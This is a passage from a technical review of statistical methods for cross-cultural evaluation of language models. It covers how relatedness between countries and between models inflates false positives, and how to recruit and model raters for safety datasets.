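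For location, they used a Gaussian process, which also estimates how quickly resemblance between countries fades with distance. This rate varied widely between outcomes. For countries 1,000 kilometres apart, the estimated correlation was 0.96 for traditional values (95% interval 0.81 to 0.99) but 0.42 for economic growth (0.07 to 0.90).

A more common but much cruder kind of multilevel model gives each region its own random intercept, an amount added to the score of every country in it. If the region is Europe, the model treats Norway as equally related to Greece and Sweden, and Greece as unrelated to Turkey. A random intercept for each country accounts for repeated observations from the same country but assumes that countries are independent of one another.

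### How the usual corrections perform

Controls for relatedness are rare in research on cultural values and somewhat more common in research on economic development. Claessens and colleagues also reviewed fifty highly cited articles on development, and 42% included at least one such control, compared with 8% of the values articles. Across the 4,308 individual analyses in both sets, they estimated that 5% of the development analyses and 1% of the values analyses included one. Articles in more prestigious journals were, if anything, less likely to include a control.

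Their simulations of how often an ordinary regression reports false links also tested the usual controls. Relatedness accounted for 20%, 50% or 80% of the variation in each of the two unconnected variables, with 100 datasets for every combination. The table shows the results when relatedness accounted for 80% of the variation in both. A sound method would still report a false link about 5% of the time.

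| Method | False links, nations related by location | False links, nations related by ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | Over 50% | Little better than no control |
| A term for each language family | Over 50% | 32% |
| Conley standard errors | At least 40% | Little better than no control |
| A term for each continent | 35% | Little better than no control |
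| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | Little better than no control |
| Covariance by location | 23% | Still too many |
| Covariance by language | Still too many | No excess |
| Covariance by both | About as good as location alone | No excess |

Conley standard errors widen the margin of error to account for similarity between neighbouring countries, but they do not change the estimated slope. Controls for continent and language family fail because some countries within each group are more closely related than others. For example, Sweden and Norway are still closer to each other than either is to India after an analyst subtracts the Indo-European average from all three.

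Averaging the predictor over a 2,000-kilometre radius avoided false links between neighbours but also missed real ones. When the true correlation was 0.3 and dependence on location was strong, both this method and continent terms detected the link less than 80% of the time. The location covariance model exceeded 80%. When dependence on ancestry was strong, only models with language covariance reliably detected even a true correlation of 0.5.

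Covariance models are therefore the best of these methods, but their false positive rate of 23% is still more than four times what it should be. The simulation also favoured the linguistic covariance model, because the related data were generated with the same kind of matrix that the model uses to correct for relatedness. Nobody analysing real countries knows the true matrix, so the near-perfect results for ancestry are best read as showing what the method can do when its assumptions hold.

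Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve significant published correlations, six on development and six on values, to test whether controlling for relatedness between countries changed the findings. They used only results that they could first reproduce from available data, and they registered the list before fitting the new models. With the controls, six of the twelve correlations had 95% intervals that included zero. Four of these were development findings, which weakened after controlling for location, and the other two were values findings, which weakened after controlling for ancestry. Some correlations shrank by as much as half.

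The six findings may still be true, because an interval that includes zero usually also includes sizeable effects, and some of these studies covered only 28 nations. Claessens and colleagues also mostly tested the simplest version of each claim, without the other variables the original researchers had included. Their results show that accounting for relatedness can turn a significant finding into an inconclusive one, and that this happened often among the twelve findings they tested. That set is too small, and not random enough, to estimate how much of the literature would weaken.

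### Applying this to *Which Humans?*

The geography check in *Which Humans?* resembles the methods that did badly in these simulations. Each nation contributes a single agreement score, so the random intercepts must belong to larger groupings, such as regions. The simulations used fixed terms for continents, not random intercepts, so they do not give an error rate for this check. But both approaches have the weakness of treating all members of a group alike. Bromham and colleagues criticize random grouping factors for the same reason, because they leave related cultures clustered within and between groups. The check also does not account for shared ancestry across regions, such as the links between Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which were all in the group of nations closest to GPT.

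The finding has therefore not been tested for the effect of relatedness between countries, though it may still hold. The correlation of −0.70 is large enough that it could shrink considerably and still differ clearly from zero. GPT's nearest neighbours also include Uruguay, Andorra and Germany, so the English-speaking countries do not account for all of the pattern. But if most of the pattern is a contrast between societies of European descent and everyone else, it may reflect only a few independent historical events.

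A reanalysis would be fairly cheap, because the survey data and Claessens and colleagues' code are public. It could go as follows:

1. State the claim as a prediction, for example that a model will agree less with a culturally distant nation than with a close one of similar wealth.
2. Collect fresh answers from current models and calculate an agreement score for each nation.
3. Measure cultural distance on one half of the survey questions and agreement on the other half, so that the same answers do not enter both variables.
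4. Simulate data for the same 49 nations with known slopes, to learn how large an effect the analysis could detect.
5. Fit four regressions, with no control, with location, with language and with both, and report the slope and interval from each.
6. Add income or internet access as a rival predictor, one at a time, because 49 nations cannot separate many overlapping variables.
7. Leave out each language family in turn and test whether the remaining nations predict its scores.
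8. Repeat the work with other plausible matrices, including one for former empires.

Splitting the questions would reduce the circularity but not remove it, because a nation that resembles the United States on one half will tend to resemble it on the other. A distance scale built from something other than survey answers would provide a stronger test. Step 7 is the most direct check on whether the pattern extends to an unfamiliar lineage. If the slope stayed well below zero throughout, the claim would be much stronger. If the interval only widened to include zero, 49 related nations would be too few to settle the question.

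### How recent studies treat countries

Recent studies have mostly improved in how they handle repeated answers, and much less in how they account for relatedness between countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts represented users in ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers.

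The study then added random intercepts for country and dilemma. For Claude, the test statistic fell from 10.8 to between 3.9 and 6.8, depending on which intercepts the statistical model included. The lean towards individualism remains, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be if the 840 responses were independent. None of these statistical models accounts for similarities between countries, such as Brazil and Mexico or China and South Korea.

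Jeripity Venkata also concludes that the error grows as a society becomes less individualist. This pattern is partly built into the measure, which subtracts a country's survey score from the model's score, so a model that gave everyone identical advice would show it perfectly. India's gap of 0.82 is also only slightly larger than Germany's 0.68, although German survey answers are 1.3 points more individualist. The trend depends heavily on Nigeria, with a gap of 1.85, and Japan, where the advice was less individualist than the survey.

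In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models answering in a language matched American values better than those of the countries where people speak it. All six models favoured American values in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. This is good evidence that the bias differs between these four languages. The study could not show why, because any explanation could be tested on only four languages, three of them Germanic.

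Arif and colleagues adjusted for geography when they compared pairs of countries, but not in their other analyses. In one of those, they told models something false about a country's customs and measured how often the models still gave advice that fitted the real custom. The models did so more often for countries that they represented as unlike the others. The correlations were 0.43 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen. Excluding the five English-speaking countries lowered them to 0.31, 0.39 and 0.61.

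The intervals around these figures come from repeatedly drawing 75 countries at random from the list, which treats each country as independent. Drawing whole language families or regions instead would probably give wider intervals. Qwen's correlation is strong enough that its interval might well still exclude zero, but the interval for Llama without the English-speaking countries runs from 0.08 to 0.52, so a wider one could include zero.

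Some claims don't need this correction. Wightman and colleagues used country of residence to predict how closely a model's answers match an individual's, and found that it explains about as much as 15 personal characteristics combined. This finding describes differences between the thirty countries in their survey without proposing a cause. They also conclude that models represent the more Western countries in Europe better. That claim uses the countries as evidence for a pattern, so testing it would require a statistical model that allows for similarities between countries such as Sweden and Norway.

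Researchers can also compare each country with its own past, using repeated surveys such as those in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. Anything a country inherited long ago and has kept is the same in every survey, so it cannot produce a false link between changes. Neighbours can still change together, as many European countries did in their attitudes to homosexuality, so this comparison removes only part of the problem.

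### The models are related too

Language models also share origins, so agreement among several models is weaker confirmation than studies often take it to be. Developers build new models from the same base model, train on much of the same web text, and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Rystrøm and colleagues note that the two smaller Gemma models in their study were distilled from a more capable model, and they describe GPT-4-turbo as a distilled version of GPT-4. Their regression has a random intercept for each model, which accounts for repeated answers from the same model but treats the six models as unrelated, although they come from two developers.

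In the scores published by Wightman and colleagues, models from the same developer mostly resemble each other. The ten systems they tested come from four developers, and two of the ten are one Mistral model at different reasoning settings. On the questions that all ten answered, average agreement with Europeans was 0.58 and 0.59 for the two GPT models, 0.61 for both DeepSeek models, and between 0.70 and 0.75 for the three Claude models. Mistral is the exception, with 0.71 for its large model and 0.58 for the other at both settings. When the systems are grouped by developer, the effective number of groups is 3.8.

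Models from different developers can also be alike. Arif and colleagues found that the distances between countries in their three models correlated with one another at 0.70 to 0.86. They attribute this mainly to how the models' shared training text describes countries. Jeripity Venkata found almost exactly the same bias in Claude and GPT-5.4.

Jeripity Venkata rightly argues that the result for Japan is not peculiar to one model, because all three models gave Japanese users less individualist advice than the survey predicts. But this agreement does not rule out a shared source of error. All three may have learned from the same outdated descriptions of Japan, as Jeripity Venkata suggests. They were also compared with the same survey, so if its questions make Japan look more individualist than it is, all three will appear to be wrong in the same direction.

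If the errors of ten models had a correlation of 0.6 with one another, their average would carry only about as much information as 1.6 independent models. An analyst can add a second proximity matrix for models, with high values for systems that share a base model or teacher and lower values for those that share only a developer. Companies often do not disclose this ancestry, so grouping by developer is a reasonable minimum, although it misses distillation between companies. Testing more models, even fifty, does not increase the number of independent countries in a study of 49 nations.

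### Whether correction removes real effects

Critics of these corrections object that real causes often act through the history that countries share. If Protestantism made northern Europe more individualist, and individualism makes a model agree with northern Europeans, an analyst who removes everything that related countries share might remove the effect of individualism along with the error.

Whether this happens depends on the causal structure, which researchers can draw as a causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose that shared history affects both a country's cultural distance from the United States and the amount of English text its people write, and that the amount of text affects a model's agreement. Distance and agreement will then be correlated even if distance has no effect on agreement. Bromham and Yaxley call this link through history a back-door path.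 Controlling for history blocks the path but preserves any real effect of distance, because countries with similar histories can still differ in distance.

The right controls depend on the causal diagram. Suppose that cultural distance causes people to write less in English, and that this is why models agree with them less. Controlling for the amount of English text would then remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure, because that text is a step between cause and outcome. Likewise, if the claim is that models favour countries settled from Britain, controlling for language ancestry would remove much of the effect, because ancestry is the proposed cause.

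Controlling for a variable can also create a false link. A chatbot may be popular in a country because its people are culturally close to Americans, or because the model agrees with them. Among countries where it is equally popular, the culturally distant ones will tend to have higher agreement, so controlling for popularity would produce a false link between distance and agreement. Claessens and colleagues therefore ask researchers to draw a diagram for each study and choose controls from it, and they list a communist past and colonial status as possible additions.

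An analyst needs the diagram to decide which variables belong in the regression, and the covariance model to allow for related errors. Bromham and Yaxley point out that dependence between neighbours is more than a missing variable, because it also breaks the assumption that observations are independent. Adding region or latitude to a regression may not fix that.

Even when done correctly, controlling for ancestry makes estimates less precise if the predictor itself closely follows ancestry, as many values do. If four fifths of the variation in cultural distance lies between lineages, comparisons within lineages can use only the remaining fifth, and other things being equal, the margin of error on the slope more than doubles. A real effect can then be indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out the control would reduce the margin of error, but only by counting the same history several times.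 More informative data would come from closely related countries that differ sharply in their cultural distance from the United States, or from lineages that earlier studies left out.

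## Recruiting raters and modelling their ratings

A dataset can contain ratings from thousands of people and still cover very few cultures. Its builder has to decide how many countries to recruit from, how many raters to recruit in each, which items they rate, and how to model the ratings statistically.

### Many raters in few countries

Suppose that raters differ from one another with a variance of 1, and that countries' averages differ with a variance of 0.04. If N raters are spread equally over C independent countries, then:

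variance of the mean = 0.04 ÷ C + 1 ÷ N

The table applies this to 2,000 raters. In the middle row, 20 related countries provide only as much information as 11 independent ones. This matches the result for PLURAL's 20 countries when those in the same zone had a correlation of 0.5.

| Countries | Country term | Rater term | Variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
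| 5 independent | 0.0080 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 | 122 |
| 20 related, counting as 11 | 0.0036 | 0.0005 | 0.0041 | 251 |
| 20 independent | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 416 |

The last column gives the number of raters, each from a separately drawn country, who would be as informative as the 2,000 raters in that row. An analyst who treated all 2,000 as independent would report a standard error of 0.023 in every row. With five countries, the actual standard error is 0.092, four times as large.

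Recruiting more people in the same five countries barely helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.008. With twenty independent countries, 167 raters would be enough to reach that level, or about eight per country. If the twenty countries were equivalent to 11 independent ones, it would take 229 raters.

Real ratings suggest that a country variance of 0.04 is a modest assumption. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to judge how offensive social media comments were. Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, countries for 2.9% and larger regions for 0.7%. If we rescale the individual variance to 1, the country variance is about 0.07. Even a variance this small can matter, because country differences average out only over the number of countries, while the much larger individual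 differences average out over thousands of people.

The country term drops out when the dataset includes every country that the claim covers. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that sampling justifies adjusting for clustering only if the target population includes groups missing from the sample. For an average over five named countries, the variance is therefore 0.0005, and adding the country term would make the margin of error needlessly wide. If someone presents the same average as a finding about human cultures, the variance must include the country term. If a builder draws twenty countries at random from a list of 92 and makes a claim only about that list, the country term shrinks by about 22% (20/92).

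The variance between countries is also hard to estimate when there are few of them. Bryan and Jenkins (2015), in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, examined surveys with thousands of people per country but at most about thirty countries. Estimates of individual effects, such as the effect of age, were reliable. When countries are few, however, models tend to underestimate both the variance between countries and the standard errors of country effects. Bryan and Jenkins illustrate the problem using a two-step calculation that first estimates an average for each country and then analyses those averages, so the sample size in the second step is the number of countries.

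Even if five independent countries were measured perfectly, a 95% interval for the variance between countries would run from about 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. With twenty countries, it would run from about 0.6 to 2 times the estimate.

A single unusual group of raters can therefore decide a result. Davani and colleagues tested whether people in countries culturally closer to the United States found fewer comments offensive. The link was not statistically significant with all the countries included (p = 0.18), but it was when China was excluded (p = 0.005). Chinese raters had reported unusually little offence, which might reflect Chinese norms or the particular people recruited, more than two thirds of whom were aged 30 to 50. Even with 4,309 raters, the study could not establish which explanation was right.

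### Dividing a budget between countries and raters

Adding a country usually costs more than adding a rater, since the builder may need a translation, a local recruiter and new quality checks. Snijders (2001), in *Sampling*, gives a rule for the number of raters per country that makes an average most precise for a given budget:

n = √(c₁σ² ÷ c₂τ²)

Here c₁ is the fixed cost of a country, c₂ is the cost of a rater, σ² is the variance between raters and τ² is the variance between countries. If a country costs $1,000 and a rater costs $10, then with the variances used above, n = √(100 × 25) = 50. The table compares three ways to spend $30,000.

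| Countries | Raters per country | Total raters | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.0030 |

The plan with the fewest raters gives the most precise average. Since the total budget does not appear in the formula, a builder with more money should add countries and keep the number of raters in each the same.

The rule assumes that countries are independent, so it needs a correction when the only countries available are related to those already chosen. Adding related countries reduces only the part of the country variance that they don't share. If their correlation is r, that part is τ²(1 − r), which replaces τ² in the formula. With r = 0.5, the best number of raters per country rises from 50 to 71, so the same budget covers about 17 countries instead of 20. A country from a new lineage also reduces the shared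 part, so it may be worth paying more to include.

Fifty raters per country are too few for a dataset that reports on each country separately. If opinion is evenly split on a yes/no question, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. A dataset therefore needs more raters in Kenya to test whether a model can answer as Kenyans do than to estimate an average over many cultures.

### Eight safety datasets

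The most direct evidence on whether raters' cultures affect safety judgments comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo's *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). They looked for datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where the raters came from, by following citations from well-known datasets and searching major conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety". Only 8 of 1,062 candidate records qualified. A keyword search also finds other kinds of papers, so this is not the share of all safety datasets that record such details, but it shows how little data researchers have.

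They placed each rater's country in a cultural zone of the Inglehart-Welzel map and fitted a multilevel model. For rater i and item j, its fullest additive version is:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + zoneᵢ + demographicsᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

H is the rating and β₀ the overall average. The rater effect u accounts for some people being stricter than others, the item effect v accounts for some items being worse than others, and e is the residual. The demographics are age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. A logistic version of the model was used for yes/no ratings. The model was then fitted with and without zones to test whether including them significantly improved the fit.

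| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Countries recorded | Reduction in rater variance from adding zones | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | 50 of birth, 2 of residence | None | No |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 10 of birth | 18.5% | Yes |
| PRISM | Conversations with chatbots | 1,303 | 69 of birth, 34 of residence | 1.1% | Yes |
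| DICES-990 | Conversations with chatbots | 119 | 2 of residence | 6.5% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 16 of longest residence | 2.1% | No |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 21 of residence | 4.8% | Yes |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | 5 of nationality | 1.1% | Yes |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1,416 | 8 of residence | 3.2% | Yes |

Adding zones to demographics improved predictions of ratings in six of the eight datasets. NLPositionality could hardly have shown an effect, since 97% of its raters were from one zone. D3, which Davani and colleagues collected, was the only dataset in which the effects of age and gender clearly differed between zones. It was also by far the largest, and the only one that balanced age and gender within zones.

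The effects are mostly small. Adding zones reduced the variance between raters by 4.6% on average, or 2.7% without CulturalFrames, so most disagreement is between people from the same zone. Zones still matter because differences that are small on average can be much larger on particular items. However, a developer could not predict much about an individual rater from their zone alone.

### Adding countries to the model

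The model has terms for raters, items and zones but not for countries. It treats two Germans as no more alike than a German and a Swede, because Germany and Sweden are both in the Protestant Europe zone. Leaving out countries makes results look more statistically significant than they are. The model also cannot represent links across zones, such as the one between Britain and Germany.

Suppose there are two zones with two countries each and 200 raters per country. The variance between countries is 0.04, and zones have no effect. By chance, the two countries in one zone will often be stricter than the two in the other. A model without a country term would treat all 800 raters as independent, so it would show a significant difference between zones about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

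DICES-990 is an extreme case because all of its raters lived in India or the United States. Saakyan and colleagues also tried replacing zones with quadrants of the map or with countries' scores on its axes, and every version fitted this dataset equally well. With two countries, each version is the same comparison between Indians and Americans, so the result can't show that cultural zones are what matters. In D3, Davani and colleagues found four times as much variance between countries as between regions, which suggests that a model with only large groupings misses most of the geographic variation.

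An analyst can add an effect cₖ for the rater's country, k:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + zoneᵢ + demographicsᵢ + cₖ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

An ordinary multilevel model treats these effects as independent and, as Bryan and Jenkins note, as exchangeable, which means that nothing known beforehand marks any two countries as especially alike. To allow for relatedness, the analyst lets the effects of countries k and l covary:

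covariance of cₖ and cₗ = τ² × λ × Pₖₗ

P is the proximity matrix, and λ measures how closely the country effects follow it. For Norria and Sudria, the invented countries with a proximity of 0.45, a τ² of 0.04 and a λ of 0.5 give a covariance of 0.009. If λ is 0, the country effects are independent again. The covariance model is the same as in the previous section, but applied to individual ratings instead of national scores.

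Few of the eight datasets could support this model on their own. Two, five or eight countries are too few to estimate λ, so the analyst would have to take a value from a larger survey and try several alternatives. D3 has enough countries for a rough estimate. PRISM has more, but British and American raters dominate it.

Even this model describes only how strict raters from each country are overall. Raters from two countries can be equally strict on average but object to different things, such as blasphemy in one country and insults against gay people in the other. Adding an effect for each combination of country and item would capture these differences, and the effects for related countries could covary in the same way.

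### Items that only one group calls unsafe

To find culturally sensitive items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants, according to whether a country leans towards traditional or secular values and towards survival or self-expression values. They called an item culturally sensitive if one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe while every other quadrant with usable ratings would judge it safe. A quadrant's ratings were usable if it had at least three raters who were not all of the same gender, age group or, in two of the six datasets analysed, ethnicity.

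One example from D3 is a comment attacking the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant called it harmful, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The score is calculated as follows:

1. Before seeing any ratings, assume that every possible unsafe rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely in each quadrant. Statisticians call this a Beta(1,1) prior.
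2. Add the ratings. For the five out of five, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the comment unsafe is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984.
3. For the zero out of eight, the same probability is 0.5⁹, or 0.002.
4. Multiply the first probability by one minus the second: 0.984 × 0.998 = 0.98.

The item counts as sensitive because its score is above 0.5. But an item can also pass this threshold on much weaker evidence. If two of a quadrant's three raters call an item unsafe, the probability for that quadrant is 0.69, which is enough if the other quadrants clearly call the item safe. If only one of the three calls it unsafe, the probability is 0.31, so one person's answer can decide whether the item counts as culturally sensitive.

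Chance alone can produce many such items. Suppose there is no cultural difference between two quadrants, and 30% of people in each would call an item unsafe. If one quadrant has three raters and the other has 15, the smaller one will wrongly appear to be the only one that objects about 19% of the time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 of a quadrant's raters cuts this to about 2%, because all three raters in the smaller quadrant would then have to call the item unsafe.

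In the real data, the average share of sensitive items across six datasets was 10.5% at the 0.5 threshold and 3.4% at 0.7. This average gives equal weight to NLPositionality, which has nine usable items, and D3, which has 4,453. Pooling all the items gives about 11.5% at 0.5 and 4.0% at 0.7. The figures at 0.7 are a safer guide to how often quadrants really disagree, although the stricter threshold also misses real disagreements in quadrants with few raters.

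Saakyan and colleagues calculated the 10% figure as a share of all usable items, safe or unsafe, although they describe it as a false negative rate and as the share of unsafe items that a culturally narrow group of raters could miss. They also added together the items missed when each quadrant is left out in turn. In D3, leaving out only the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 289 items, or 6.5%, while leaving out only the secular, survival quadrant would miss 12. These figures exclude items rated unsafe in two or three quadrants, so a dataset with raters from only one quadrant could miss more.

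The separate priors treat each quadrant's ratings as unrelated to the others', which is unrealistic because a violent threat is likely to seem unsafe everywhere and a recipe is likely to seem safe. A model could instead base each prior on ratings from the other quadrants and of similar items. Suppose those ratings suggest an unsafe rate of about 20%, and the analyst gives that rate as much weight as five ratings. Five unsafe ratings out of five would then give a probability of 0.75, so the comment about the Church would still count as sensitive. Two out of three would give only 0.23. The analyst has to estimate the weight from the data, because too much weight on the prior would hide a small group's real objections.

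Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace raters. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, to predict each quadrant's judgment, and prompted Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imitate raters. On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four models did better than a baseline that always answered "unsafe". They did not consistently beat it on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. The researchers concluded that models were unreliable substitutes for human raters.

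That conclusion is sensible for these models, but it does not show how the strongest current systems would do. The test also limits how high any model can score, because if three people's votes determine the correct answer for a quadrant, even a model that predicted the quadrant's true opinion would often be marked wrong.

Models were slightly more useful for choosing which items to send to a wider range of raters. On a test set that was half sensitive and half safe, Gemma scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of sensitive items a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Flagging every item would score 0.67. A model trained on D3 did not transfer to the other two datasets, so builders would first need diverse ratings of items like their own.

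### Crossed and nested designs

In a fully crossed design, every rater judges every item. In DICES-350, for example, 123 raters all judged the same 350 conversations. Larger datasets usually cross items with countries or regions instead, so raters from every country or region judge each item, but each rater sees only some of the items. In D3, each participant rated 40 comments, and every comment had at least three raters from each of eight regions. In a nested design, each culture's raters judge a different set of items.

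Crossed designs, in which raters from each culture judge the same items, are better for comparing cultures because differences between items cancel out. Suppose ratings have a variance of 1 between items and 1 between raters, and two countries each have 100 raters who all judge 100 items. The difference between the countries' averages has a variance of 0.02 if they judge the same items and 0.04 if each judges its own. Separate sets of items might also differ systematically, which adding raters would not correct.

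This weakens the most striking result from the eight datasets, the 18.5% reduction in variance between raters that zones produced in CulturalFrames. Because that dataset has a nested design, the reduction could mean that raters from some cultures were stricter or that the images they saw contained more stereotypes. Saakyan and colleagues left CulturalFrames out of their search for sensitive items because raters from different quadrants never judged the same images.

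Nested designs are better for material that only local people can judge, such as a joke that depends on regional politics. Having raters in every country judge the same items also requires either translation or a shared language, and both tend to favour items that make sense everywhere. A reasonable compromise is to give all raters a common set of items and add a local set for each country. Researchers can use the common items to compare how strict each country's raters are, while still covering local material that an international list would miss.

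PRISM has neither kind of overlap, because each participant rated their own conversations. A low score could therefore come from a strict rater or a bad conversation. In Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having at least ten people rate each of 2,582 prompts.

One person's ratings of different items are linked, as are ratings from people in the same country. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by simulating comparisons between two models, one made slightly worse. With comments that people had rated in batches of 20, a test of accuracy seemed to need only 500 ratings to tell the models apart, but it needed 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch's raters together. An analysis can account for this only if the dataset gives each rater a lasting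 identifier. NLPositionality identifies only sessions, which may not correspond to individual people.

Pandita and colleagues recommend considering more raters per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed number of ratings over more items was better in all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better in 14. These findings seem to conflict, but the aims differ. Pandita and colleagues compare models, while *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* predicts how a panel would rate a broad set of items. Someone looking for disagreement between cultures needs several raters from each culture on the same item, so the recommendation from Pandita and colleagues fits better. A builder who only wants each country's average can use more items with fewer raters on each.

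### Country of birth, residence or nationality

A rater who was born in Nigeria, holds a British passport and lives in Canada could count towards any of three countries. Saakyan and colleagues preferred to classify raters by country of birth or longest residence. They argue that recent migrants may not yet have absorbed the values of their new country, and that some people on paid rating platforms may report whichever nationality earns them the most.

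They compared these options using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra terms. A negative number in the table means that adding zones improved the model.

| Dataset | Basis for the rater's zone | Change in AIC |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Birth | −7.3 |
| PRISM | Current residence | −4.2 |
| PRISM | Birth and residence combined | +11.6 |
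| DIVE | Birth | −7.5 |
| DIVE | Nationality | +7.0 |
| NLPositionality | Longest residence | +4.3 |
| NLPositionality | Current residence | +5.1 |

Birth was the best option in PRISM and DIVE, though only slightly better than residence in PRISM. NLPositionality barely supports longest residence, because neither option improved the model and the difference between them was tiny.

Country of birth predicts ratings better, but it isn't the right choice for every dataset. A developer who wants to serve people living in Canada should count the Nigerian-born rater as Canadian, because that person is one of the users. Country of birth is better for studying the influence of the culture someone grew up in, although emigrants differ from people who stayed. DIVE has raters born in 50 countries, but all of them lived in Britain or the United States, so it can't show how people living in the other 48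 would judge the images. Builders should record all three countries and the number of years spent in the current one, because this information is hard to recover later.

### Who online panels reach

Plans for a balanced sample often fail because online panels have few members in some countries. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in their five test countries to judge their models, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan instead, so the human evaluation included no African country.

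Even in panels with enough members, the members tend to be more connected and educated than other people in their country. Agarwal and colleagues make this criticism of PRISM, whose participants were mostly white and highly educated. To allow for unrepresentative raters in their own test, they asked raters which reply was more typical of values in their country, rather than which they preferred. This is practical, but it measures internet users' beliefs about their compatriots, which may include stereotypes.

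Language requirements narrow the pool further. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported a high level of English, which excludes few Australians but most Brazilians and Vietnamese. Within each region, at most 60% of participants could be of one gender, at most 60% could be aged 18 to 30, and at least 15% had to be 50 or over. However, these quotas do not make English speakers in Brazil resemble other Brazilians.

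Adding more countries will not correct a bias that all the panels share. If online raters everywhere are 0.1 points more permissive than the people around them, the average will be 0.1 points too permissive however many countries it covers. With 2,000 raters in twenty independent countries, that error is twice the standard error of 0.05, which does not include this bias.

A builder can detect such a bias by asking raters a few questions from the Integrated Values Survey and comparing their answers with those of their country's national sample. If the raters are much more secular, for example, the builder can give more weight to religious raters or recruit more of them. Weighting helps only if the religious people on the panel resemble those outside it. Otherwise, the builder needs a local survey organisation that can reach people offline or in their own language. Hiring one raises the fixed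 cost of each country, so the same budget will cover fewer countries with more raters in each.
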